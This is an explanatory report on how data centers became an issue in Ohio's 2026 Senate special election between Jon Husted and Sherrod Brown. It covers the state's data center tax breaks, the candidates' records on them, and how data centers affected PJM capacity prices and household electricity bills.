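# Data centers in the 2026 Ohio Senate race and the Republican memo that called them an "anchor"

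## The Senate seat, the candidates and the committee that wrote the memo

In August 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, sent artificial intelligence companies a private memo about the Ohio Senate race. The committee wrote that Senator Jon Husted was in danger and that data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to the text in ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026). On 3 November Husted lost to the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who led by about two percentage points when the Associated Press called the race.

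### The vacancy and the special election

Ohio elected JD Vance, a Republican, to the seat in 2022 for a six-year term. He resigned in January 2025 to become Donald Trump's vice president. Ohio law lets the governor appoint a replacement, who serves until 15 December after the next statewide election held more than 180 days after the vacancy, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States Senate special election in Ohio*. For Vance's seat, that was the November 2026 election. Governor Mike DeWine, also a Republican, chose his lieutenant governor, Husted, on 17 January 2025. Vance swore in Husted four days later, according to the Ironton Tribune's *Jon Husted sworn in as Ohio’s newest U.S. senator* (2025).

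The election is called "special" because it fills only the rest of Vance's term. Unofficial May primary results from the Hancock County Board of Elections (2026) list the office as "US Senator Unexpired 01-03-2029". The winner serves about two years instead of six and has to run again in November 2028 to keep the seat.

The same rule on vacancies could let Brown take office early. Husted's appointment ends on 15 December 2026, and Brown (2026) told supporters in *Answering your questions* that he could take the oath then if the Senate is still in session. Otherwise he will wait until the next Congress opens on 3 January 2027.

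### Husted and Brown

Husted, who was 59 at the election, made his career in state government. According to Ballotpedia's *Appointed senator and former senator face off in Ohio's U.S. Senate special* (2026), he served in the Ohio House of Representatives from 2001 to 2009, the last four years as speaker, and then in the state senate until 2011. He was secretary of state, the official who oversees Ohio's elections, from 2011 to 2019, and lieutenant governor under DeWine from 2019 until his appointment to the U.S. Senate.

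The data center dispute came to focus mainly on Husted's time as lieutenant governor. One of his campaign advertisements credited him with leading efforts to attract "the biggest economic projects in state history". The Brown campaign later used a similar claim about data centers against him.

Husted gave up what looked like a certain run for governor in 2026 to take the Senate seat, according to Donaldson (2026) in *Ohio's 2026 US Senate race*. He planned to present himself as the "Ohio guy" against Brown, the "D.C. guy", even though Husted was by then the one working in Washington.

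Brown, 73, has held office for most of the past fifty years. He entered the Ohio House in 1975, served as secretary of state in the 1980s, and represented an Ohio district in the US House from 1993 to 2007. He then spent three terms in the US Senate, where he built his reputation on labor and manufacturing. In November 2024 he lost his seat to the Republican Bernie Moreno, by 50.1 percent to 46.5. In August 2025 he announced that he would run for Vance's old seat, and told the Statehouse News Bureau that he could not sit out while Senate Republicans voted on taxes and health care.

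Husted was the incumbent, but Jessica Taylor, who covers Senate races for the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates elections, thought Brown was closer to filling that role. In remarks quoted by Ballotpedia, she noted that Husted had won statewide in his own right only twice, in 2010 and 2014, both very good years for Republicans. (Ohio elects its lieutenant governor on a joint ticket with the governor, so he shared his later victories with DeWine.) Voters knew him less well than they usually know a sitting senator. That probably made it easier for Brown, who had the money to try, to shape their opinion of him.

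Husted had no opponent in the primaries of 5 May 2026. Brown beat Ron Kincaid, an IT professional, by 708,005 votes to 83,350, or roughly 89 percent of the vote, in the unofficial count in The Vindicator's *2026 primary* (2026). Bill Redpath, a Libertarian, and Gregory Levy, an independent, were also running in the general election.

### Why both parties wanted the seat

Republicans went into the election with 53 Senate seats and Democrats with 47, counting two independents who sit with them. Democrats needed a net gain of four to take control, because Vice President Vance could break a 50–50 tie for the Republicans. Republicans were defending 22 of the 35 seats on the ballot, but many of those were in states that Trump had carried comfortably.

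Ohio was closely fought in presidential elections for decades, but Trump won it by about 8 points in 2016 and again in 2020, and by 11.2 points in 2024, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*. Democrats thought they could compete there only because of Brown, who lost by 3.6 points in 2024, running well ahead of the party's presidential ticket. While an ordinary Democrat would have had to make up a double-digit deficit, Brown had to improve on his last result by less than four points, in a midterm year with a Republican in the White House.

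Brown raised $10.1 million in the first three months of 2026 against Husted's $2.9 million, and had about twice as much in the bank on the eve of the primary, $17 million to $8.1 million. To help close the gap, the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, had announced $79 million in advertising reservations for Ohio by early May, and its Democratic counterpart, Senate Majority PAC, responded with $40 million, according to CBS News' *Ohio Senate race set between Jon Husted, Sherrod Brown after projected primary*. Total advertising spending eventually passed $500 million, according to a *Columbus Dispatch* count that Stevenson cites.

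### The National Republican Senatorial Committee

The NRSC is the Senate Republicans' official campaign committee. It recruits candidates, raises money, commissions polls and buys advertising, and it can give money directly to candidates within federal limits. Democrats have an equivalent committee, and both parties have similar ones for the House. The Senate Leadership Fund is a "super PAC", which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it makes its spending decisions independently of the candidate.

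All of these tools act on voters' opinion of a candidate. The memo concerned their opinion of an industry, which the NRSC said a party committee could not repair, so it asked the companies to persuade voters themselves. Isenstadt (2026) first reported the memo on 19 August, the day after its date, in *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive*. The NRSC had a reason to put the danger strongly, because it had a candidate to save in Ohio and was writing to wealthy companies whose help it wanted.

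### What a data center is

A data center is a large building full of servers, which are computers that store information and run programs for people elsewhere, and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. *Quick Facts*, a guide from the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state agency that represents residential utility customers, lists the servers' uses as cloud storage, streaming video, apps, websites, business operations and AI.

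AI needs an unusual amount of this equipment, both to train models and to run them. Training a model means running calculations over enormous quantities of text, images and other data on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Once the model is in use, every request takes more computation, so the need for chips grows with the number of users and how much each of them asks for. The chips work best close together because they constantly exchange data, and nearly all the electricity they draw turns into heat. A data center for AI is therefore a very large building that needs a lot of power and cooling but few permanent workers for its size. Rising use of AI is the main cause of the current wave of construction, according to *Data Center Policy in Ohio* (2026), a cost-benefit study by the policy consultancy Scioto Analysis.

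The biggest data centers are called "hyperscale", and the Consumers' Counsel says a large one can use up to as much electricity as 100,000 homes. Some Ohio sites can use far more. Meta's campus at New Albany, near Columbus, has 637 megawatts of operating capacity, according to Cleanview's *Data centers in Ohio* (2026), which tracks sites using permits, utility filings and satellite images. An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average, so at full capacity the campus would use about as much as half a million homes.

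Scioto Analysis estimates that Ohio's data centers use enough electricity in 2026 for 5.7 million homes, slightly more than the 5.4 million in the state. That estimate may be too high. Amazon, Google, Meta and QTS, which builds data centers and leases them out, together have about 3,900 megawatts in operation in Ohio, according to Baxtel's trade directory, *Ohio Data Center Market*. At full capacity, their data centers would use enough electricity for a little over three million homes, which is still a very large amount for one industry in one state. Other companies' data centers would have to make up the large difference to reach Scioto's figure.

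Not all of Ohio's data centers are for AI. Amazon opened cloud-computing data centers around Columbus in October 2016, Facebook (now Meta) announced its New Albany campus in 2017, and Google bought land there in 2018, all several years before chatbots became popular. Cleanview does not label campuses as AI or non-AI because most new ones can do either kind of work. The candidates and the NRSC mostly did not separate the two either, so "data centers" in the campaign meant both the older cloud buildings and the new AI projects.

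### How many Ohio has

During the campaign, people usually said that Ohio had "more than 200" data centers. The Consumers' Counsel gives that number, and Downs (2026) wrote in *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?* that more than 200 were in operation. No government database can confirm the figure, and the private ones count different things.

Many published figures come from Data Center Map, an industry directory. *Data Centers in Ohio*, by the law firm Bricker Graydon, and Signal Cleveland's *Where are Ohio data centers located* both use it. The Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown, separating sites in operation from those that companies are building, planning or only holding land for. Axios' *Ohio's data center surge faces local resistance* (2026) includes a separate analysis.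 Cleanview counts only whole buildings. Some directories count facilities, which can be single rooms, so ten companies' rooms in one building may appear as ten data centers.

| Source | Date of count | Operating | Planned or under construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricker Graydon (Data Center Map) | November 2024 | not given | not given | 172 |
| Signal Cleveland (Data Center Map) | late December 2025 | not given | not given | 217 |
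| Axios | December 2025 | about 200 | about 100 | about 300 |
| Seets and Radde (Data Center Map) | 19 February 2026 | 166 | 57 | 223 |
| Cleanview (buildings only) | 15 November 2026 | 82 | 193 | 275 |

The February figures suggest that Data Center Map's earlier total of 217 also included sites that did not yet exist. "More than 200 in operation" matches the Axios analysis but not Data Center Map's count of 166. Cleanview's operating count is about half of that, partly because it concentrates on large campuses and leaves out many small facilities. Its figures are probably more useful for an argument about electricity or land, since a directory counts a room of servers in a downtown office block and a 600-megawatt campus as one entry each.

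Ohio's national rank varies for the same reason. It was fifth by total in December and sixth in February, but fourth if only operating sites count, behind Virginia, Texas and California.

The sources agree more closely on the direction of change. Cleanview counts 11 buildings online in Ohio at the end of 2016 and 80 in 2026, with 53 more under construction. Most of the growth so far has been around Columbus, which had 113 of the 217 facilities in the December count, compared with 23 around Cleveland and 20 around Cincinnati. Newer projects are spreading out. Seets and Radde found that 87 percent of operating data centers nationwide are in urban areas, while 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas. Baxtel's data show the same pattern in Ohio, with a Meta project near Bowling Green, a Google project outside Lima and a QTS campus in Van Wert, all in the northwest, and the largest planned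 campuses in the south.

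## Ohio's tax breaks for data centers and what Husted and Brown did about them

Ohio's legislature created the state's main tax break for data centers in 2011, eight years before Husted became lieutenant governor. Brown nonetheless claimed on social media that Husted gave out-of-state corporations "two-and-a-half billion dollars" in tax breaks to fill Ohio with data centers, according to WVXU's *Republicans worry data centers will cost Jon Husted his Senate seat* (2026). The amount is a reasonable estimate, but other people made most of the decisions that led to it.

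### The sales-tax exemption

Ohio's sales tax is 5.75 percent, and counties add their own. Most companies pay it when they buy computers. The tax is a heavy cost for data centers because servers, electrical gear and other specialized equipment take up more than 60 percent of a typical construction budget, according to the Ohio Chamber of Commerce Research Foundation's *Economic Impact of Data Centers in Ohio* (2025), an interim study by three economists for the state's business lobby. Companies that the state approves for the sales-tax exemption don't pay the tax on servers, networking hardware, cooling systems, software or building materials. The exemption also covers equipment that generates a data center's electricity, so a company can build a private gas-fired power plant without paying the tax. Several policy analysts and lobbyists told Signal Akron, a local news site, that this surprised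 them.

The exemption got little attention when it passed in 2011, according to Sivaraman's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*. In June 2013 Governor John Kasich, a Republican, signed a budget that widened it, as the law firm Vorys told clients at the time. The 2017 budget widened it again by slightly relaxing the investment required to qualify, according to Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* (2026). That change was one of dozens of provisions in the bill, and in 2026 Marcy Kaptur, a Democratic congresswoman from Toledo, ran an advertisement against her opponent for voting for the bill.

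To qualify, the companies operating a data center must together invest at least $100 million at the site within three consecutive calendar years, according to the text of the law published by FindLaw. They must also pay at least $1.5 million a year in wages there, enough for about twenty jobs at the industry's average pay in Ohio. A company that rents space in someone else's data center can share the exemption if the state agrees.

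A company that wants the exemption applies to the state. The Ohio Department of Development reviews the project, and the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, a small state board, votes on whether to grant the exemption, how much of the tax to waive and for how long. The company then signs an agreement with investment and payroll targets, and buys its equipment without paying the waived tax.

A full exemption on $1 billion of servers costs the state $57.5 million. The Chamber's economists use a combined state and county rate of 7.25 percent, which brings the total loss to $72.5 million. Google's first Ohio data center was a $600 million project, and its reported tax break of $43.5 million is exactly 7.25 percent of that. Companies save again when they replace their servers every few years, because the new ones are also exempt for as long as the agreement runs.

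Smaller companies have usually received a 50 percent exemption, but the three largest, Amazon, Meta and Google, have much better terms. They signed agreements with Ohio between 2014 and 2018, while Kasich was governor, according to Cleveland.com's *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026). Each agreement waives the whole tax at any data center the company builds in Ohio and lasts 15 years, or 40 if the company invests $8 billion. The three companies account for about three quarters of the state's data center development. Most legislators did not know about the agreements until June 2026.

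Because the agreements have no cap, the cost to the state rises with whatever the companies spend. The exemption cost Ohio $4.4 million in 2016, $554.9 million in 2024 and $1.57 billion in 2025, according to state tax department figures reported by CBS News. The state had forecast about $135 million for 2025. At 5.75 percent, $1.57 billion is the tax on roughly $27 billion of purchases. The Chamber's economists had expected $40 billion of investment over the six years from 2025 to 2030, so companies apparently bought about two thirds of that amount in the first year alone. (Some of those purchases probably replaced old servers, which the projection may not count.)

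### Property-tax abatements and JobsOhio grants

Local governments, rather than the state, grant property-tax abatements. They usually waive 75 percent of the tax for 15 to 30 years, according to Signal Ohio. Schools and local services lose the revenue, although some communities negotiate payments in return. New Albany charges data centers a minimum annual payment during the abatement and for five years afterward.

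JobsOhio is a private nonprofit corporation that recruits employers to the state and funds its work with profits from Ohio's liquor business. It pays grants to companies, whereas an exemption or abatement is tax that a government does not collect. Cooper (2026), in *JobsOhio Testimony*, told legislators that the corporation had given a data center company an incentive only once, to Amazon in 2014 and 2015. JobsOhio gives the Department of Development background on projects considered for sales-tax exemptions but has no vote on the exemptions. Fortune (2015) reported that the state separately approved more than $81 million in tax credits for Amazon in 2014.

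### Where the $2.5 billion comes from

Brown's $2.5 billion figure came from supporters of the industry. Saurav Roychoudhury, an economist at Capital University, and two colleagues calculated it for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which wants to keep the exemption. They estimated the taxes that state and local governments gave up for data centers from 2017 to 2024 through sales-tax exemptions, job credits and property-tax abatements. The figure is approximate, and the interim version of the study gives only a range of $2 billion to $3 billion.

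The economists presented the tax breaks as a good investment because data centers generated $5.2 billion in state and local taxes over the same years, about two dollars for every dollar given up. That total includes taxes paid by suppliers and by businesses where workers spend their wages. The direct taxes in the study's table come to $1.24 billion, about half the value of the tax breaks. The ratio also assumes that none of the data centers would have come to Ohio without the tax breaks, which the economists did not believe.

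Several other totals of similar size circulated during the campaign. A state spreadsheet that Signal Ohio obtained lists exemptions promised to 18 companies. *Tax breaks for data centers have huge costs for Ohio* (Stein, 2025) gives a projection by Policy Matters Ohio, a left-leaning research group.

| Amount | Calculated by | What it counts | Past or future |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | Economists for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce | All state and local tax breaks, 2017–2024 | Past (estimate) |
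| $1.57 billion | Ohio Department of Taxation | State sales tax in 2025 | Past (actual) |
| $2.3 billion | Ohio Department of Development | Sales-tax exemptions for 18 companies, some lasting until 2058 | Commitments, with no cap |
| $1.6 billion | Policy Matters Ohio | State and local sales tax on investments that Amazon, Google and Microsoft announced over two years | Future, if the exemption covers all of them |

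News reports disagree about the $2.3 billion, which includes $600 million each for Amazon, Google and Meta. Signal Ohio describes the $600 million as a total over 40 years, while Cleveland.com describes it as an annual amount. Signal Ohio is almost certainly right, because the state based the figure on $8 billion of investment, and the tax on $8 billion at the combined rate is $580 million. But the companies have already spent so much that the real total will probably be much higher.

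The $2.5 billion figure Brown uses includes 2017 and 2018, before Husted became lieutenant governor. Leaving those years out would make little difference to the sales-tax part. Ohio gave up only about $20 million in fiscal year 2019, according to Bloomberg Government, while the state and local sales tax forgone for 2024 alone came to $722 million, more than a quarter of the $2.5 billion. Most of the money went uncollected while Husted was in office, but much of it under agreements that Kasich's administration had signed.

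### Husted's record before 2026

Husted left the state senate to become secretary of state before the legislature passed the exemption in 2011, and his new office had no authority over taxes. Amazon, Meta and Google all signed their statewide agreements while he was secretary of state. The Ohio Channel, which broadcasts state government events, lists the leaders of both legislative chambers and the head of JobsOhio among the officials who joined Kasich to announce Facebook's New Albany data center, but it does not list Husted.

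Husted's involvement began when he became lieutenant governor in January 2019. A month later Google announced its $600 million project in New Albany, and Husted said in a press release that Ohio was becoming "the tech capital of the Midwest". In June 2023 he, DeWine and JobsOhio announced a $7.8 billion investment by Amazon (JobsOhio, *Amazon Web Services to Invest $7.8 Billion in Ohio*, 2023). That August he took part in Google's announcement of another $1.7 billion. On 18 June 2024 Google announced a further $2.3 billion at its data center on the south side of Columbus. A photograph in WYSU's *What to do with data centers in Ohio?* (2025) shows Husted at a Google announcement that month. He called data centers "essential to our digital lives" in a statement quoted by Ferenchik (2024). In December 2024, weeks before his appointment to the US Senate, he and DeWine announced another $10 billion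 from Amazon. The five projects add up to more than $22 billion.

At the August 2023 announcement, Husted said Google had been offered no tax credits or other public incentives for the expansion, the Associated Press (2023) reported. That can only have been true of new incentives, because Google already had its statewide agreement, which exempted the equipment in every data center it built in Ohio.

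Husted promoted these projects, but as lieutenant governor he had little formal power over them. The position comes with no vote in the legislature, no veto and no seat on the Tax Credit Authority. He could press DeWine to change the policy or attach conditions to it, and he could have argued for limits in public. *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried* reports that Brown criticized Husted in an interview with WCPO, saying he could have set guardrails while he helped lead the state.

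The criticism is fairer than Brown's August 2026 statement that Husted "pushed the legislature" to give the $2.5 billion, which WYSU quoted in *Ohio's US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers*. Husted strongly supported the exemption, according to the article, but the legislature had created it and widened it twice before he became lieutenant governor. Sivaraman's detailed account of Husted's record doesn't mention him promoting any bill to expand it. The $2.5 billion also includes property-tax abatements, which local governments granted and Husted did not control.

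As a US senator, Husted had no say over Ohio's taxes. He continued to defend data center investment in 2025, but by late July 2026 he had changed his mind about the tax exemption and said Ohio should stop awarding it.

### Brown's record before 2026

Brown's involvement was earlier and much smaller. In 2010, during his first term in the US Senate, he secured $2.8 million for a research center near Dayton to develop water cooling for large data centers. In 2015 he issued a press release welcoming Amazon's investment in central Ohio. Sivaraman found no other public statement by Brown on data centers during his time in Congress.

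JobsOhio negotiated the Amazon deal over about a year, according to a 2015 Associated Press report. Amazon planned to spend about $1 billion on three data centers in the Columbus suburbs of Dublin, Hilliard and New Albany, and promised 1,000 jobs over several years, paying about $80,000 each. US senators don't vote on state tax breaks, so Brown, like Husted, was praising a decision that others had made. But the deal included the kind of state help he later condemned. When Brown began criticizing data centers in 2026, Husted's campaign and the Senate Leadership Fund both used the press release to accuse him of hypocrisy.

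Brown had some reason to change his mind, because the exemption cost Ohio 350 times as much in 2025 as in 2016. But he didn't call for an end to the tax break until June 2026, after DeWine had paused it. Husted promoted data centers for six years as lieutenant governor in the administration that was awarding the exemptions, while Brown publicly welcomed one company's investment in 2015.

### The attempts to end the exemption

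Republican legislators added a provision to the June 2025 state budget that would have ended the exemption for future projects. DeWine vetoed it, citing the industry's economic benefits, and the legislature did not try to override him, according to the Ohio State University Farm Office (2026). In March 2026, state senators Kent Smith, a Democrat, and Louis Blessing, a Republican, introduced a bill to limit the exemption starting in October 2027, but it stalled in committee.

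That same month Moreno, the Republican who had beaten Brown in 2024, objected to a $4.5 million tax break that the Tax Credit Authority had approved for Ark Data Centers, owned by the investment firm Carlyle, to expand in Akron and Independence. Ark was to receive a 50 percent exemption for ten years and create ten jobs. In a letter of 16 March (Office of Senator Bernie Moreno, 2026), he called this "a sweetheart deal for Wall Street", calculated the cost at $450,000 per job and asked Carlyle to give the money up. The Chamber's economists put the cost of all incentives higher, at more than $1 million per direct job. Moreno did not call for repeal, but he made much the same complaint about tax breaks as Brown did in his advertisements four months later.

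DeWine changed course once the cost for 2025 became public. On 27 May 2026 he suspended new awards while a committee of legislators studied the subject (Levy, *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons*, 2026). He continued to defend the industry. In June he said that Ohio should have "data centers under our conditions" (WYSU, *Gov. DeWine says data centers are the 'future'*, 2026), and he told WCPO that people who criticize data centers often do not realize they use them every day.

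The case for the exemption depends largely on how many data centers would have gone elsewhere without it. When a reporter asked DeWine's office in January 2025 whether the tax breaks were necessary, a spokesman pointed to Amazon's latest $10 billion investment, according to Route Fifty's *Serious concerns raised over proliferation of Ohio data centers* (2025). That investment doesn't show that Amazon needed the tax break. The same article quotes a Microsoft executive who could not recall any site decision that depended on tax incentives.

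The Chamber's economists estimated that ending the exemption would cut investment by 35 percent and reduce Ohio's tax revenue by $500 million a year by 2030. Their method does not seem to support so large a drop. They calculated that the tax would raise building costs by 6 to 8 percent, and applied an "elasticity" of –0.45. That usually means investment falls by 0.45 percent for each 1 percent rise in cost, which would make the loss about 3 percent. Ohio would then collect sales tax on nearly all the same purchases. The economists also concede that tax breaks alone "rarely sway location decisions", and that power, land, fiber-optic connections and skilled workers matter more. But 38 states have some form of the exemption, so a company choosing between two otherwise similar sites could easily avoid the tax by building outside Ohio. Construction unions made this argument to legislators. The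 exemption probably wins Ohio some projects, but far fewer than the 35 percent estimate implies.

The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, defended the exemption on different grounds. Lawson (2026), in *Getting Data Center Policy Right*, compared it with Ohio's long-standing exemption for manufacturers' equipment. If a state taxes both the equipment a business uses and the products it sells, customers pay tax on top of tax. Lawson therefore wanted to keep the sales-tax exemption and look harder at local property-tax abatements, which shift costs onto residents and other businesses and can favor large operators. *Ohio economists believe taxpayer-subsidized data centers a bad idea* (The Times Leader, 2026) reported that 10 of 14 economists surveyed thought the incentives were an inefficient way to create jobs, but Lawson's argument against double taxation doesn't depend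 on job creation. However, the exemption also favors large operators, since a company that invests less than $100 million pays the full tax. A consistent rule against taxing business equipment would have no such minimum.

In June legislators drafted a compromise, House Bill 646, that would have halved future sales-tax exemptions and reduced the maximum property-tax abatement. Companies that built their own power plants or used old industrial sites would have received better terms. Late on 10 June, in the last scheduled session before the election, Republican leaders called off the vote, according to Signal Akron. Amazon, Meta and Google would have kept their existing agreements even if the bill had passed, so most of the data centers being built in Ohio would still have had the sales-tax exemption.

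## What data centers have done to electricity bills in Ohio

Data centers have made electricity more expensive for Ohio households, mainly by pushing up what PJM, the company that runs the regional grid, pays power plants to be available. This has added a few hundred dollars to a typical household's bills over several years. Brown's supporters blamed data centers for increases of "thousands of dollars", which is far too high for almost any home.

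### How a data center raises other people's bills

The three main charges on an Ohio electricity bill are for generation (making the power), transmission (moving it long distances on high-voltage lines) and distribution (the local poles and wires), according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Understanding Your Electric Bill*. AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, owns wires but cannot own power plants under Ohio law. Its customers' power comes from a wholesale market that PJM runs for all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia.

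A data center can raise the generation part of the bill through the capacity price. PJM pays power plant owners both for the electricity they produce and for promising to be available when demand is highest. It buys these promises at auction, normally three years ahead. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every plant receives the same price. A planned data center adds to the forecast, so PJM has to accept more expensive offers. Ratepayers then pay the higher price for all the capacity they need, not only for the extra amount, even if the data center is never built.

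Transmission costs can rise because a large data center often needs new high-voltage lines and substations, and a utility normally recovers their cost from all its customers. If the data center opens late or uses less power than its owner promised, the other customers pay for more of the equipment.

The third way data centers affect bills is through the price of energy itself. PJM runs the cheapest available plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs at a given moment largely sets the price. Because data centers run day and night, PJM has to use more expensive plants during many hours than it otherwise would.

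Wholesale power in PJM cost $76.16 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 and $114.50 in the first half of 2026, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for problems. A megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, slightly more than an average household uses in a month. Energy accounted for $23.47 of the increase, capacity for $13.22 and transmission for $1.06.

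The monitor has calculated the data centers' share of capacity costs only. Without that share, power would have cost $103.40 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, $11.11 less than it did. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centers had also raised energy and transmission costs, but he did not say by how much.

Data centers probably do not explain most of the rise in energy prices. Total demand on PJM's grid grew by only 2.5 percent, and the price increase came almost entirely in January and February, when energy averaged $155 and $82 per megawatt-hour. From March to June it cost between $40 and $48, slightly less than the average for the first half of 2025.

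### PJM's capacity prices

PJM sets the capacity price for "delivery years" that begin in June. The price for 2025/26 was more than nine times the previous year's. The table's prices and total charges come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column gives the monitor's estimate of how much of each year's charges data centers caused.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Total charges | Amount due to data centers |
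|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | not given |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Over the four expensive auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46.2 percent of the charges. Their share fell from nearly two thirds in the first auction to 38.2 percent in the latest, even though data center demand in PJM's forecasts rose from 7,927 to 21,470 megawatts. A price cap that state governors and PJM agreed on after the first jump helps explain the fall. The last three auctions all reached the cap, so additional data centers could no longer push the price up. The monitor calculated that the 2026/27 auction would have cost $19.3 billion without the cap.

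The cap also holds down the payments that are supposed to attract new power plants. The latest auction, in July 2026, left the region 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability standard (PJM, 2026). PJM says the region will have a smaller reserve but will not necessarily run out of power.

The monitor estimates the effect of data centers by comparing each auction with a hypothetical one with no data centers, existing or planned, and the same supply of power plants. That is a reasonable way to measure what data centers add to demand, but it doesn't explain why supply failed to keep up. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) call data centers "the primary driver" of the risk of shortages. They also blame slow permits, scarce equipment and uncertainty about PJM's future rules, all of which discourage companies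 from building plants.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put more of the blame on PJM. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on AI and energy. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimated that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Even if they are right, data centers could still have raised the price, because an error in the model costs more when power is already scarce.

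Any claim about Husted's effect on electricity bills has to account for regional capacity pricing. The last two auctions set a single price for all of PJM, so a data center in Virginia raises the price in Ohio as much as one in New Albany does. The 3,900 megawatts that Amazon, Google, Meta and QTS operate in Ohio equal about a third of the data center demand in PJM's forecast for 2026/27. Most of the data centers behind the price increase were probably in other states, and Ohioans would have paid for the increase those caused even if Ohio had never offered a tax break.

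### What the capacity price costs a household

Suppose a household uses 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) when demand on the grid peaks, for example on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning running. Its capacity cost for a year is 0.003 × 365 × the price per megawatt per day.

At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, that comes to about $32 a year. It rises to $296 at the 2025/26 price and $360 at the 2026/27 price, which took effect in June 2026. The household now pays about $329 a year more than it did two years earlier, or $27 a month. Based on the monitor's estimate for the 2026/27 auction, data centers account for about $163 of the $360.

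These figures apply to a household whose supplier passes on the full auction price. Many suppliers buy some of their power under long-term contracts, so their customers may pay less, or pay the increase later. PJM also adjusts for reserves and for the reliability of each type of plant, which would lower the latest figures by about 6 or 7 percent.

The monitor's wholesale figures give a similar amount. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, which the federal government considers average, would have paid about $10 a month more because of data centers in the first half of 2026. The worked example's figure for 2026/27 is higher, at about $14 a month, partly because the capacity price rose in June and partly because the household in the example uses a lot of its power at peak times.

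### How much bills rose, and why

Ohio's utility regulator surveys bills for customers on each utility's standard rate. In July 2026, 900 kilowatt-hours cost them $199 in Columbus, $189 in Cleveland, $188 in Dayton, $184 in Akron, $175 in Toledo and $171 in Cincinnati, according to Signal Ohio's *Electric bills hit new highs across Ohio, state data shows* (2026). Bills statewide were 12 percent higher than a year earlier and 62 percent higher than in July 2016. The size of the increase depends on the starting year, and an earlier Signal Ohio analysis (2025) found that a household's bill for 750 kilowatt-hours rose only 30 percent from July 2015 to July 2025, from $107 to $139.

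Ohio's residential price per kilowatt-hour rose about 56 percent in a decade, faster than in the rest of the country, according to *The price of electricity is up in Ohio* (Halloran, 2026). Maureen Willis, head of the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, called the result an "affordability crisis" (Hunnell, 2026, *Data center surge driving up electric costs across Ohio, consumer advocate warns*).

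Higher generation charges caused most of the increase. AEP Ohio told Signal Ohio that its average customer's generation charge had risen by 103 percent in five years. That fits the jump in capacity prices, but bills were sometimes just as high before it. The record bill in Columbus came in May 2024 and was about a dollar higher than the July 2026 bill, while Toledo's record came in June 2023. The first high capacity price took effect in June 2025, so it cannot have caused either record.

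Several other things pushed bills up. Coal plants closed, and PJM was slow to connect new generators. Gas turbines are so scarce that a new gas plant can take five to seven years to reach the market. Companies can build wind and solar projects faster, but Ohio subjects them to much more regulatory scrutiny. Tom Bullock of the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, also blamed steel tariffs, poor grid maintenance and higher fuel prices from the war with Iran. AEP calculated that its distribution rates rose by 36 percent, mainly because equipment and labor cost more. Large factories, including Intel's chip plant near Columbus, are also adding demand.

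John Seryak, an engineer who advises the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, doubted that data centers deserve all the blame they receive. He said utilities were treating optimistic guesses about future data centers as fact when deciding what to build. If he is right, ratepayers are partly paying for data centers that will never exist. Utilities would then be responsible for some of the cost, though the data center boom would still be behind it.

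Greg Lawson of the Buckeye Institute went further, telling Ohio legislators that data center activity was "not meaningfully correlated with energy price increases" and blaming restrictive permitting for the lack of new power plants (Lawson 2026, *The Buckeye Institute Testifies Before Select Committee on Data Centers*). He has a good case on supply, since prices would have risen much less if companies had been able to build plants quickly. But a shortage also requires rising demand, and he gave the legislators no data for his claim about correlation, which is hard to reconcile with the monitor's figures.

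### The claim that bills rose by "thousands of dollars"

Pro-Brown advertising accused Husted of "causing electric bills to spike by thousands of dollars", according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Most viewers would probably take that to mean their own yearly bill, which could not have risen that much for an average household. At the July 2026 rate, a Columbus household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays about $2,380 a year, so an increase of $2,000 would mean it used to pay less than $400. At the July 2016 rate, it paid about $1,420. Its yearly bill therefore rose by about $970 over the decade, from all causes.

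The claim is more plausible as a running total. Over slightly more than two years at 2026 rates, the Columbus household would pay $2,000 more than it would have at 2016 rates. But that total includes everything that has raised bills since 2016.

Data centers account for much less. From June 2025 to election day, the higher capacity price cost the household that needs 3 kilowatts at peak about $400 extra, and data centers were responsible for roughly $260 of its capacity charges. By May 2029, when the last delivery year in the table ends, data centers will have cost it about $630. Their effect on energy prices would add to this, but only by about $250 a year even if they had caused the entire rise in the first half of 2026.

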